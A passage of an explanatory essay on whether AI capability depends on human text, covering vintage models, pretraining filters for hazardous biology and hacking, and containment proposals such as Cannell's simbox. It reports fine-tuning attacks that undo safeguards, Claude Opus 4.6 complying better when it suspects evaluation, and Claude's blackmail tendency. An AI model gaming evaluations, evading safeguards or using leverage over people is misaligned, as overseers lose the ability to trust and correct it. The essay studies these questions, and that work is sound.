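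Stern and colleagues also found that the models began to lose their skill with the earlier material as soon as training switched to text. Mixing 5% of the earlier material into every batch of text preserved the skill but did not significantly improve the prediction of text. Artificial data may be poorly suited to a first stage of training, and better ways to mix it in are still possible. The largest model in these experiments also had fewer than a billion weights.

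### The case for a remaining benefit

Yamaguchi and colleagues, who published a month earlier, reached a more favourable conclusion with bigger models. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens, and judged them mainly by ten tests of reading, science and common sense. The first stage was usually 500 training steps on interleaved brackets.

They tried three model sizes on four mixtures of text. The average score rose by at least 0.6 percentage points in nine of the twelve combinations, and the mean gain across those nine was 1.6 points. One model with three billion weights scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while its counterpart without the first stage scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The first stage, on brackets, used about 1% of the computation and saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. The average gain fell to 0.6 points at seven billion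 weights, though that model was also trained on less text for its size.

Earlier researchers thought brackets prepare a model for grammar, because sentences contain phrases within phrases. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign of this, since only one of the twelve combinations had a stable gain on BLiMP, a test of grammar. The ability to find and repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a long passage improved much more reliably. Their results with other artificial data fit this pattern. Cellular automata, which require the model to look back at a particular cell, helped about as much as brackets, while a task that only required the model to notice whether a token had appeared before lowered the average score by 7.2 points.

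These results don't directly contradict those of Stern and colleagues. A model could get better at retrieving information from a long passage, and so answer more questions about it, without a noticeable change in its average loss. Yamaguchi and colleagues also never varied the starting values of the weights, the change that removed the advantage in Stern and colleagues' study, and they ran most configurations only once. They did find that 500 extra steps on ordinary text had almost no effect, so additional computation alone doesn't explain their gains. Somebody now needs to run their ten tests on large models with the better starting values.

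One of their smaller experiments may matter more for the dispute about culture. When they removed all web pages from the training mixture, leaving only code and mathematics, the benefit of the brackets fell from 1.9 points to 0.2. Better retrieval seems to help only when the training data contains something worth retrieving. All the models in these studies were trained on human writing. At best, the artificial data helped them learn somewhat more from it, much as self-play improves language models already trained on a great deal of text.

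Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all of the pretraining on artificial data and then add only a small, carefully chosen amount of text to teach meaning. The experiments so far give little reason to expect this to work with cellular automata or brackets. They do not rule out richer artificial data, and a model could also get its knowledge of the world from cameras, robots or laboratory instruments. But somebody would have to show that such a model becomes generally capable, not just that it predicts web pages better.

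### Games without instructions

All the tests so far involve language, which favours a learner trained on text. The games in Chollet's ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, give no verbal instructions, so a player has to learn by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

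The models caught up within months. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

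These scores show that a model trained on text can deal with things nobody has described to it. Chollet's second degree of generalisation, the ability to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, fairly describes what the models now do in these games. The games also differ more from anything in pretraining than AdA's tests did from its practice puzzles.

It is harder to say how much the text contributed. The models that scored under 1% in March had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so text alone was not enough. The change between March and November probably came more from reinforcement learning, better use of computation during the test, and perhaps practice on similar games. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points because of the setup alone, so a score reflects the software around a model as well as the model itself.

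The scores also don't show that text was necessary. To find out, researchers would have to test an equally large model on the same games after training it in many simulated worlds without any text. No such model is publicly known. If one did well, human text would seem to be a convenient way to produce this kind of adaptability, but not the only way.

The games are also only partly unfamiliar. People designed them for other people to work out, and human writing is full of ideas that help, such as obstacles, keys, goals and testing one thing at a time. A model could have learned those ideas from stories, manuals and code before it saw its first game. A world that no human had designed, where mistakes took weeks to show, would be a harder test of whether what a model learns from text carries over.

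## What a model loses when part of the human record is withheld

Developers can also train a model on human text but leave some of it out, such as everything written after a certain date or about a certain subject. The model may lose only the facts in the missing text, or it may lose general skills as well.

### Models that stop at a date

A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen historical date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on recent web pages, using the same amount of computation.

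The twin does better than Talkie on average in standard tests. It has a clear lead on knowledge questions, but many of these are about things nobody had heard of in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed the anachronistic questions, the gap shrank by about half. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, so Talkie evidently learned these skills about as well from the older text, despite missing 90 years of writing.

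The other half of the knowledge gap may come mainly from the quality and subjects of the text rather than its dates. All of talkie's text was scanned from paper, and older scanning software makes many mistakes. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" came out as "e^merald ^reen". In controlled experiments, models trained on such scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would spoil the experiment. Levine and colleagues also suspect that the old collection covers a different mix of subjects.

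The wording of the tests also matters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, present TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several other models on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing the questions that required modern knowledge made little difference to the scores. They then had a language model rewrite some of the remaining questions in the prose of around 1800, so that someone baking cookies might bake "biscuits at the hearth".

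| Model | Latest text it learned from | Correct, modern prose | Correct, older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B leads talkie by 15 points in modern prose and by less than 2 in older prose. Each version favours models that learned from similar writing, but the narrower gap shows that a vintage model's low score can reflect unfamiliar phrasing more than poor common sense. Still, the old text seems harder to learn from, since talkie has more than three times as many weights as Qwen3-4B and over eight times as many as GPT-2 XL.

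Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted talkie among the largest vintage models. In October, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) described a model for classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presented several trained on Polish text written before 1918.

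### How later facts leak in

To check whether a vintage model's knowledge really stops at its date, researchers measure how much descriptions of historical events surprise it. If the model gives a description probability p, and the description is n bytes long (roughly its number of letters), the surprise is

−log₂ p / n.

Levine and colleagues applied this to nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found similar rises for other vintage models, while a modern model's surprise stayed about the same across the centuries.

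Individual leaks can go unnoticed in an average. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. The 13-billion-weight version knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had run a program to find anachronistic phrases, but it missed some documents. Some archives misdate modern documents, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books.

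Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals. Catalogues often use the year of the first issue, so a journal that began before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later.

Such leaks seem to be rare. Across the vintage models Luo and colleagues tested, at most 0.1% of answers about events after their training cutoffs gave both the right year and correct details, and at most 0.9% gave correct details alone. But the models also did poorly on the period their training data covered. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and details for 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for only 6.2%. A model's failure to recall an event is therefore weak evidence that the event was missing from its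 training data.

### Learning to program without having heard of computers

Researchers can also use vintage models to test the ability to learn, by teaching them something that did not exist when their texts were written. Levine and colleagues tested vintage and modern models on short Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few finished programs as examples, and a problem counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in 100 attempts.

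The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with more training. Their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the function that decodes it. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but Talkie was allowed 100 attempts, so a lucky edit is hard to rule out.

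Talkie comes much closer to its modern twin when both are trained on many examples of a task. In *talkie-1930-coder*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ricdomolm reports fine-tuning talkie (training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples) on 100,000 step-by-step records of software repair. Talkie then fixed 4.48% of the faults in a test built from real software projects (about 20 of 446), compared with 5.75% (about 26) for the twin after the same fine-tuning. The margins of error overlap.

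Both scores are very low, so the test might miss an advantage the twin would have on easier problems. Still, a model trained on almost no text about computers ended up with nearly the same score as one trained on the modern web. This suggests that the cutoff deprived talkie of knowledge of programming but did little to reduce its ability to learn it.

With enough examples, a model can learn a narrow skill without any pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion weights scored 51% on a programming test after extensive training on worked examples alone, compared with 60% when it had full pretraining first. So developers who keep a skill out of pretraining also have to keep it out of every later stage. The model trained only on examples still relied on human knowledge, because the worked examples contain a great deal of it.

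### Filtering out one subject

A date is a crude way to divide human knowledge, since it removes penicillin along with nuclear weapons. Data filtering aims at a particular subject instead. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether it could keep a model from learning about biological threats without making it worse at anything else. Their filter works in three steps:

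1. A language model reads about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology and draws up a list of key terms.
2. A program searches every training document for these terms. It keeps documents with fewer than two of them, which make up about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads each remaining document and estimates whether it is hazardous. The filter removes those above a set threshold.

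The third step matters because many harmless documents, such as hospital hygiene leaflets, mention pathogens. Running the classifier added less than 1% to the training computation. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stronger filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

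O'Brien and colleagues could not responsibly test whether the models would help someone make a weapon, so they used multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous facts. Because a model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no noticeable loss in the filtered models' reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology.

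They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a network's internal processing of dangerous material. It stopped working even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge.

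This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that remains in the weights, so further training only has to uncover it, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch, which is slower but still possible. The attack took 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, so a well-funded group could do much more training.

A much easier method is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one, so they could still use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the passage, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But no combination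 of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The danger of supplied information depends on how hard it is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could often read it without a model's help. But a model could help someone use a paper they would not have understood on their own. In a later post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable.

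O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not suppress the knowledge any better than filtering, and it often made the filtered models score higher on the tests. They suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess well. A document can get every important fact wrong and still contain the field's vocabulary and typical relationships.

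### Other filters

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering cut a model's above-chance performance on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% and preserved its useful abilities. According to a summary of the paper, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance on the four-option test is 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge.

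A filter can also act on individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The filter made learning about medicine take about 7,000 times as much computation for a model with 1.8 billion weights, and the effect was greater for larger models. Medicine is an enormous field, so a filter can work on a large subject, though it probably helps that a program can recognise medical vocabulary.

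Companies have begun to filter the data for models they release. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it removed hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. The most informative recent case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in October 2026. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

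Moonshot compared this model with an unfiltered version on finding and exploiting software weaknesses under controlled conditions. The unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filter therefore removed 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

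Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If so, the filter came too late to remove hacking material from the original pretraining, so the result is not a fair test of filtering from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology. But the score rose from 33% to 81% during a stage from which Moonshot had tried to remove hacking. Much of the gain probably came from the model getting better at programming and long tasks in general, though the filter may also have missed some relevant material.

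### Whether a model can work out what is missing

Even if a filter removes every explicit statement of a fact from the training data, the remaining documents can contain clues to it. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether a language model could piece together a fact that no training document stated. They gave a city a code name and fine-tuned a model only on distances between it and other, named cities. When asked, the model identified the city as Paris, and it could correctly answer other questions about it. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again in the prompt. Other models learned from individual coin flips that a coin was biased, or wrote down a function's rule after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

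Filtering out every sentence that states a fact may therefore not be enough to withhold it. But the method was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. The researchers had also supplied many clues about a single unknown, and Paris was already familiar to the model. A missing laboratory procedure would be harder to infer, because the surrounding literature may contain only a few indirect clues and the model has no existing knowledge of the answer.

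In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who somebody's spouse was and where that spouse was born. The models could combine the two facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, but not when they had to answer immediately. This limit seems to matter less now that models routinely reason in writing before they answer. Anyone filtering training data therefore has to consider what a model can work out later, as well as what it absorbs during training.

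The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 are the clearest evidence of how much a model can work out beyond what it was given. A developer could not keep such a model from knowing a theorem just by removing the proof, because the model might derive it from the remaining definitions and methods. The developer would have to remove much of the surrounding mathematics too, which would make the model worse at everything that depends on it.

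Facts that do not follow from other facts are much safer to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, presumably including a good deal of chemistry and ordinary biology, and still scored at chance on the harder version of the test. Models with 6.9 billion weights may reason too poorly to fill such gaps. A much stronger model might infer some of the missing biology, but it could not infer an experimental result that depends on details it lacks.

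Levine and colleagues cite a much harder test of this kind, proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It would check whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Talkie's one-line programs fall far short of that. A fair attempt would need a larger model and much stricter filtering, since a single misdated physics journal could reveal the answer.

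### Why facts are easier to withhold than skills

A fact is easiest to remove from training data when few documents contain it, a program can recognise those documents, and nothing else in the data implies it. Many of the details that make a weapon work probably meet these conditions, because people found them by trial and error, as with the bone-tipped arrow Henrich describes. Filtering works best on this kind of knowledge, which is also where the culture view is most convincing.

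Skills rarely have such clear boundaries. Talkie learned to handle sentences and numbers about as well as its twin because almost any large collection of writing teaches both. Developers would have to remove ledgers, recipes, timetables and most newspapers to produce a model that could not count. Deception would be at least as hard to filter out, since novels, histories and court records are full of people misleading one another.

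Hacking falls between the two. Some of it is facts, such as the known weaknesses of a particular program, and a filter can remove those. The rest is an understanding of how software behaves when given unexpected input, which programmers also need to prevent mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities with both good and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Moonshot's result is consistent with this, since the new model kept most of its gain in hacking despite the filter.

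Filtering removes a model's knowledge of a subject much more reliably than its ability to learn it. This may explain why the study of token-level filtering found that filters work better on larger models, while O'Brien expects them to fail as models improve. The first result concerns how much computation a model needs to learn the missing subject during training. O'Brien also worries about what a model can do with a document it is given, and more capable models need less help to use one.

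## Containing AI by restricting the world it learns from

A model trained on filtered data still learns from most of what people have written. Some researchers have proposed much broader restrictions, such as raising an AI in an invented world, teaching it science only in a dead language, or keeping it from learning about people. In most of these proposals the restricted AI would do useful work, but in Jacob Cannell's it would mainly be a test subject.

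### Cannell's simbox

Engineers test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation. Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, argues that they should do the same with powerful AI, which he thinks is probably far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A simbox, short for "simulation sandbox", is a game-like world in which AI agents grow up together while researchers observe how capable they become and how they treat one another. The researchers mainly want to evaluate the agents' design, meaning the structure of their networks and the way they learn. The procedure would go roughly like this:

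1. Researchers build a world with primitive technology. Its inhabitants have no computers, and no words for "computation" or "simulation".
2. New agents start life there knowing nothing about our world. They have to learn, cooperate and compete to survive.
3. Information flows mainly outward. The researchers can watch the agents, but the agents don't know that anyone is judging them. If an agent seems risky, perhaps only its test score leaves the simulation.
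4. Human judges score how each agent behaves when its own interests conflict with those of others. They can also inspect its thoughts. Simpler AI programs learn to predict the judges' scores, so that the researchers can evaluate many more situations.
5. The researchers improve or abandon designs that produce selfish agents, and test the promising ones in richer worlds, eventually with agents of about human ability or slightly above.
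6. They then use a successful design to train an AI for our world, with access to human knowledge.

Cannell considers an agent aligned with others to the degree that it changes the world as they would if they could. The agents never see the judges' scores, so they cannot learn to please the judges, as an AI might if people trained it directly on their ratings.

The first simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might look like the building game Minecraft, and the most advanced like a convincing fantasy world with magic in place of technology. The magic is meant to let researchers test whether a design can invent things and whether it would misuse a terrible weapon, without teaching the agents real engineering. The agents can investigate spells with hidden rules, and a powerful enough spell can stand in for a nuclear bomb.

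In Cannell's most demanding test, one agent gains power over the whole world. It can then either give up its own life to bring all the others back and empower them permanently, or keep its power forever without them. Researchers could also run several such worlds, copy the losing agents out, and ask them which winner's world they would prefer to live in.

Cannell worries more about religion than about agents discovering that they live in a simulation. An agent that expects reward or punishment after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so its good behaviour would prove little. He therefore wants worlds whose religions have no divine judgement, or whose gods judge people by rules that have nothing to do with kindness. Such worlds could be difficult to create, since beliefs in judgement after death have arisen many times among humans. He takes some encouragement from Confucianism and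 Greek philosophy.

Current models have a similar problem, because they have read about AI and can suspect that they are being tested. According to Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected that someone was evaluating it. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems. An agent that had never heard of computers would have much less reason for such suspicions. This advantage of the simbox doesn't depend on whether the agent's upbringing limits its intelligence.

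### Why the agents might stay harmless

Cannell uses an example similar to the village girl of 400 BCE. He imagines raising a genius such as Einstein or John von Neumann in a village at about that date. He thinks the result might at best be a Plato, and more likely a farmer. People today benefit from knowledge gathered over some 100 billion human lives, and he does not want to give that knowledge to an untested AI. He concludes that the capability of a real agent with limited computing power is "completely constrained by its training data".

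This is too strong if capability includes the ability to learn, which the village girl has in full. Cannell's tests depend on the difference between learning ability and knowledge, since they would reveal little about a design's potential if the agents in the simbox were poor learners. Elsewhere he says that an adult agent's capability is determined by its design, the computation it has spent on learning, and its data. The simbox is a way to improve the design while keeping computation and data low.

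Containment therefore rests on the narrower claim that an agent which learns well but knows nothing about computers, modern physics or human beings can do little harm outside its world. This is plausible for an agent of roughly human ability. Cannell concedes that a superintelligence might work out roughly what the outside world is like from a single short life, but he expects this to take about as much computing power as a whole civilisation has, and people would notice that much being used.

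That estimate dates from 2022, and AI systems now get much more out of modest amounts of computation, as OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 show. But the model that produced those results had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can infer much about a world from hardly any evidence, so Cannell may still be right about the agents he has in mind.

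A sympathetic reviewer of the proposal agreed that researchers could keep agents inside a simbox if that were their top priority, but was moderately worried about what would happen once they had to weigh it against other goals. The reviewer's main concern was that limited computing power would keep the simulated world small. A village of simulated neighbours may be enough to reveal that an agent is psychopathic, but it will not show how the agent treats foreigners. An agent in a small world with few resources may also be less ambitious than it would be in ours.

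Cannell replied that the agents would use most of the computation, and that training a large population of them together is efficient. Video games already fill huge landscapes with simple characters using little computation. He also suggested giving the world different laws of nature, under which minds are separate from matter and nobody can build a computer. The reviewer remained sceptical about the amount of computation needed and thought the project would probably fail, either because it could not compete with other ways of building AI or because developers would release their systems without enough testing.

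### Other restricted worlds

*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, 2024) proposes teaching an AI modern science in a language that died out thousands of years ago. Developers would translate a large scientific library into Sumerian and train the AI, called the "scientist", on nothing else. People would interact only with a second, less capable AI, the "reporter", which would translate the scientist's output into English only if it concerned medical research.

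Probably fewer than 1,000 people know Sumerian well, so the scientist could hardly manipulate anyone directly. Sumerian text appearing online outside scholarship would be a warning sign. A small project has already trained a model to translate Sumerian into English reasonably well, which Variengien takes as evidence that translating English into Sumerian is also possible. If there are too few Sumerian texts, developers could use Latin or pay linguists to invent a language.

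This restricts the symbolic environment but leaves most of the culture in it. The scientist would know modern chemistry as well as the translation allowed, so the proposal limits whom the AI can talk to but does little to limit its scientific ability. The translators would have to coin thousands of words for things like enzymes and clinical trials, and vagueness in those words could cause scientific mistakes. Overseers would also find it harder to check the scientist's reasoning, because they would need a translator to read it. Variengien does not vouch for the exact plan but offers it to illustrate a more general principle that an AI should have only the abilities its job requires.

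Another proposal changes the moral character of the text. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* suggests training a language model entirely on synthetic text in which the AI always behaves well, even when the humans behave badly. This could matter. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traces Claude's tendency to resort to blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that the company says its newer models no longer have the problem. If so, developers may be able to correct this kind of bad influence without replacing all the text. Another difficulty is that a person or another AI has to write the synthetic text. If that AI was trained on web pages, it would pass on much of what it had learned from them, so the method could produce a model that behaves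 better but knows just as much.

### An AI that does not model people

MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reports Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's argument that safety researchers should prioritize "approaches that work well in the absence of human models". A human model, in their sense, is an AI's internal account of what people want, approve of or are likely to do.

They illustrate the problem with an AI that designs a city's transport system. The city's engineers cannot test the design by building it, so they have to judge whether it looks good. If the AI knows only about trains, roads and passenger numbers, a design that impresses the engineers probably does so because it would work. An AI that also knows what engineers tend to approve of may have found a bad design that looks good to them.

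Bayes' theorem shows how much this could matter. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one in ten of the AI's possible designs is good, and good designs always pass inspection. If one in ten bad designs also passes, the chance that a design which has passed is good is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53.

If the AI knows how to impress the engineers and half its bad designs pass, the chance falls to

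0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18.

The engineers have approved the design in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming mistakes. An AI that pursues the wrong goal may be dangerous whatever it knows, but the worst outcomes probably require knowledge of what people care about. In a small example at OpenAI, a bug reversed the reward while a language model was learning from people's ratings, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to mark down. If the model had been rewarded only for using fewer steps in proofs, the same bug would presumably have taught it to write longer proofs.

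Restricting what an AI learns about people can make it less useful, because it needs to know something about them to help them. Each yes-or-no fact about what somebody wants can halve the number of possible plans, so ten well-chosen facts can narrow 1,024 plans down to one. But these facts also teach the AI about people. Even a puzzle contains clues about whoever made it, and a timetable contains many clues about when people sleep and work. Human supervision adds to the problem, because an AI that people regularly correct can learn what they notice and what they miss.

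Kumar and Garrabrant accept most of these difficulties. They mention theorem proving and the precise manufacture of materials as tasks that an AI might do with little knowledge of people. They also think that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds is much less likely to acquire models of people than one trained on text and video. It remains unclear how anyone would use a machine that proves theorems to make the world safer, especially if other developers are building AI that does understand people.

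### What each view implies about a limit on capability

All these proposals rely on some version of the following argument, though not all of them need every step:

1. General capability, or the dangerous part of it, depends on something in the learner's environment.
2. Developers can keep that thing out of training.
3. The restricted system is still worth building.
4. The missing thing does not return when people use the system.
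5. Other developers accept the same restriction, or cannot gain much by refusing it.

Whether capability depends on the environment in this way is what the culture, learner and open-ended play views disagree about.

The culture view implies that an AI that grows up without human knowledge will be limited in capability, because it has to rediscover that knowledge. But a simbox contains a society, and societies build up their own cultures. Cannell estimates that 1,000 high-end graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster if the agents shared most of their memory. By Henrich's equation, 100 learners can maintain any skill with a ratio α/β below about 5.2, and 1,000 learners can maintain any skill with a ratio below about 7.5. The second figure is close to his estimate for Tasmania.

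That limit would be reassuringly low if the agents lost as much in copying as people do, but agents that share memory may lose almost nothing. Anyone who relies on the culture view for containment should therefore restrict how long a simulated civilisation lasts and how freely its members copy from each other, as well as what they can learn about ours. Researchers could, for example, start each world from scratch with new agents, but they would then learn less about how a design behaves in a mature civilisation.

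On the learner view, the absence of human culture sets no fixed limit on an AI's capability. A good enough learner can master any world with regular patterns, given time and computation, and could later learn about ours the same way. While it stayed in the simbox, it would be ignorant, as the Czech twins were in their closet. This ignorance might make it harmless for a time, but it would still be capable.

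David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, will test this if it can build the learner it plans. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he wants an "endlessly learning superintelligence", and Huang and Lin describe the company's mission as "first contact with superintelligence". Silver wants to remove human data to make AI more capable, while Cannell wants to remove it partly to keep untested AI less capable. If Silver succeeds, his AI will be strong evidence that an AI can be capable without human text. The company could still study its agents in a simulated world before connecting them to ours, but it would have to rely on their isolation because it could no longer assume that their capabilities were limited.

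On the open-ended play view, a restricted world limits an AI's capability only while that world is simple. A simbox with three spells and a dozen villagers might run out of challenges as quickly as AdA's world of coloured objects did. But Cannell wants a system of magic deep enough to stand in for the history of technology, with rival agents who have strong reasons to explore it. On this view, agents in such a world would probably keep becoming more capable.

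The dilemma for the simbox is that the most informative worlds would also produce the most capable agents. A world too simple to produce a dangerous agent cannot show how such an agent would behave. Cannell proposes enriching the worlds gradually and looking for trends across many tests. This is sensible as long as ability rises smoothly. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents surprised their own researchers, which is a small sign that ability may not rise smoothly.

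In all three cases, an AI that has never encountered human knowledge will at first know very little about us. It cannot work out who runs a particular bank or what a virus's genome contains by reasoning about a fantasy kingdom. Developers can rely on this initial ignorance much more safely than on the claim that the AI could not learn such things.

### Withholding human knowledge and keeping it out

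An invented world has an advantage over a filtered archive because its builders start with nothing and decide what to add. If the builders of a simbox never add a computer, they don't have to filter one out. An archive contains whatever people happened to put in it, which is how late documents slipped into talkie's training text.

Developers still cannot build a world without using their own knowledge, and writing every tree, tavern and conversation by hand would be very expensive. Cannell expects language models to help create the worlds and improvise their details, but those models are trained on text about our world. A blacksmith whose lines come from a language model might mention something "running on autopilot" because the phrase is common in English. Human players could also bring in outside ideas, and Cannell thinks a few may have to enter the world to guide the first agents. Developers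 could check the text and limit the agents' language to words that suit the setting, but this is another form of filtering and has some of the same problems.

Complete secrecy may not be necessary. An agent learns very little from a stray metaphor, and talkie did not learn modern history from the few late documents that got into its training. A leak matters more if an agent can reason well about it, remember it and discuss it with others, and researchers will want agents to have these abilities. So a level of leakage that is harmless in early tests might be unacceptable in later ones.

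Keeping knowledge out is much harder once people start using the system. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. Any system that reads its users' documents will come across subjects its developers left out, and one with a web browser can search for them. If the system also keeps learning after release, as Silver wants, restricting its early training may only delay its learning about those subjects.

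Developers can reply that they control how a system is used as well as how it is trained. A theorem prover doesn't need a browser, and the Sumerian scientist never talks to the public. For a system with one job, such limits may be acceptable, and they can make a restriction on training last much longer. But a general assistant is useful largely because it can read a customer's files and find things out. The more general a system's work, the more likely it is to pick up the knowledge that was kept out of its training.

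The simbox avoids this difficulty during testing because its agents never have to help anyone. The difficulty returns at the last step, when the developers train an AI of the approved design on human knowledge. Cannell's proposal contains AI only during testing, so from then on people would have to rely on the evidence that AI of this design treats others well.

### Usefulness and competition

How much a company loses by restricting what an AI learns from depends on what the restriction removes. Filtering out hazardous biology is cheap and leaves a model's other abilities intact, so the company loses little. An AI that had learned only from a fantasy kingdom could not do accounting, and a company that sold it in place of an ordinary language model would soon lose its customers.

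Cannell defends simboxes on the grounds that they need only produce information. A developer makes many trial runs before settling on a final design, and Cannell thinks these could take place in simboxes. In the ideal case, a project that would have needed N training runs would need N + 1, because the approved design has to be trained once more on human data. If the project would have needed 20 runs of equal cost, the extra run adds 5% to the total.

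Cannell's estimate is optimistic for companies that build language models. Their trial runs are useful because they measure how well a model learns from text and does the work that customers want. A run in a fantasy world could not replace them, so a company would have to pay for simboxes on top of its usual experiments. The design that learns best in a simulated village may also be a poor one for learning from a trillion words. The estimate would make more sense for someone like Silver, who already plans to train agents in simulated worlds.

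Even if a cautious company accepts the drawbacks of restricting what its AI learns from, its rivals can go on training with the whole internet. If their systems are more useful, they may attract the customers and investment. The restriction would protect people only from the company that was already careful. This may be the most serious practical problem for any broad restriction, and it applies whichever of the three views is right.

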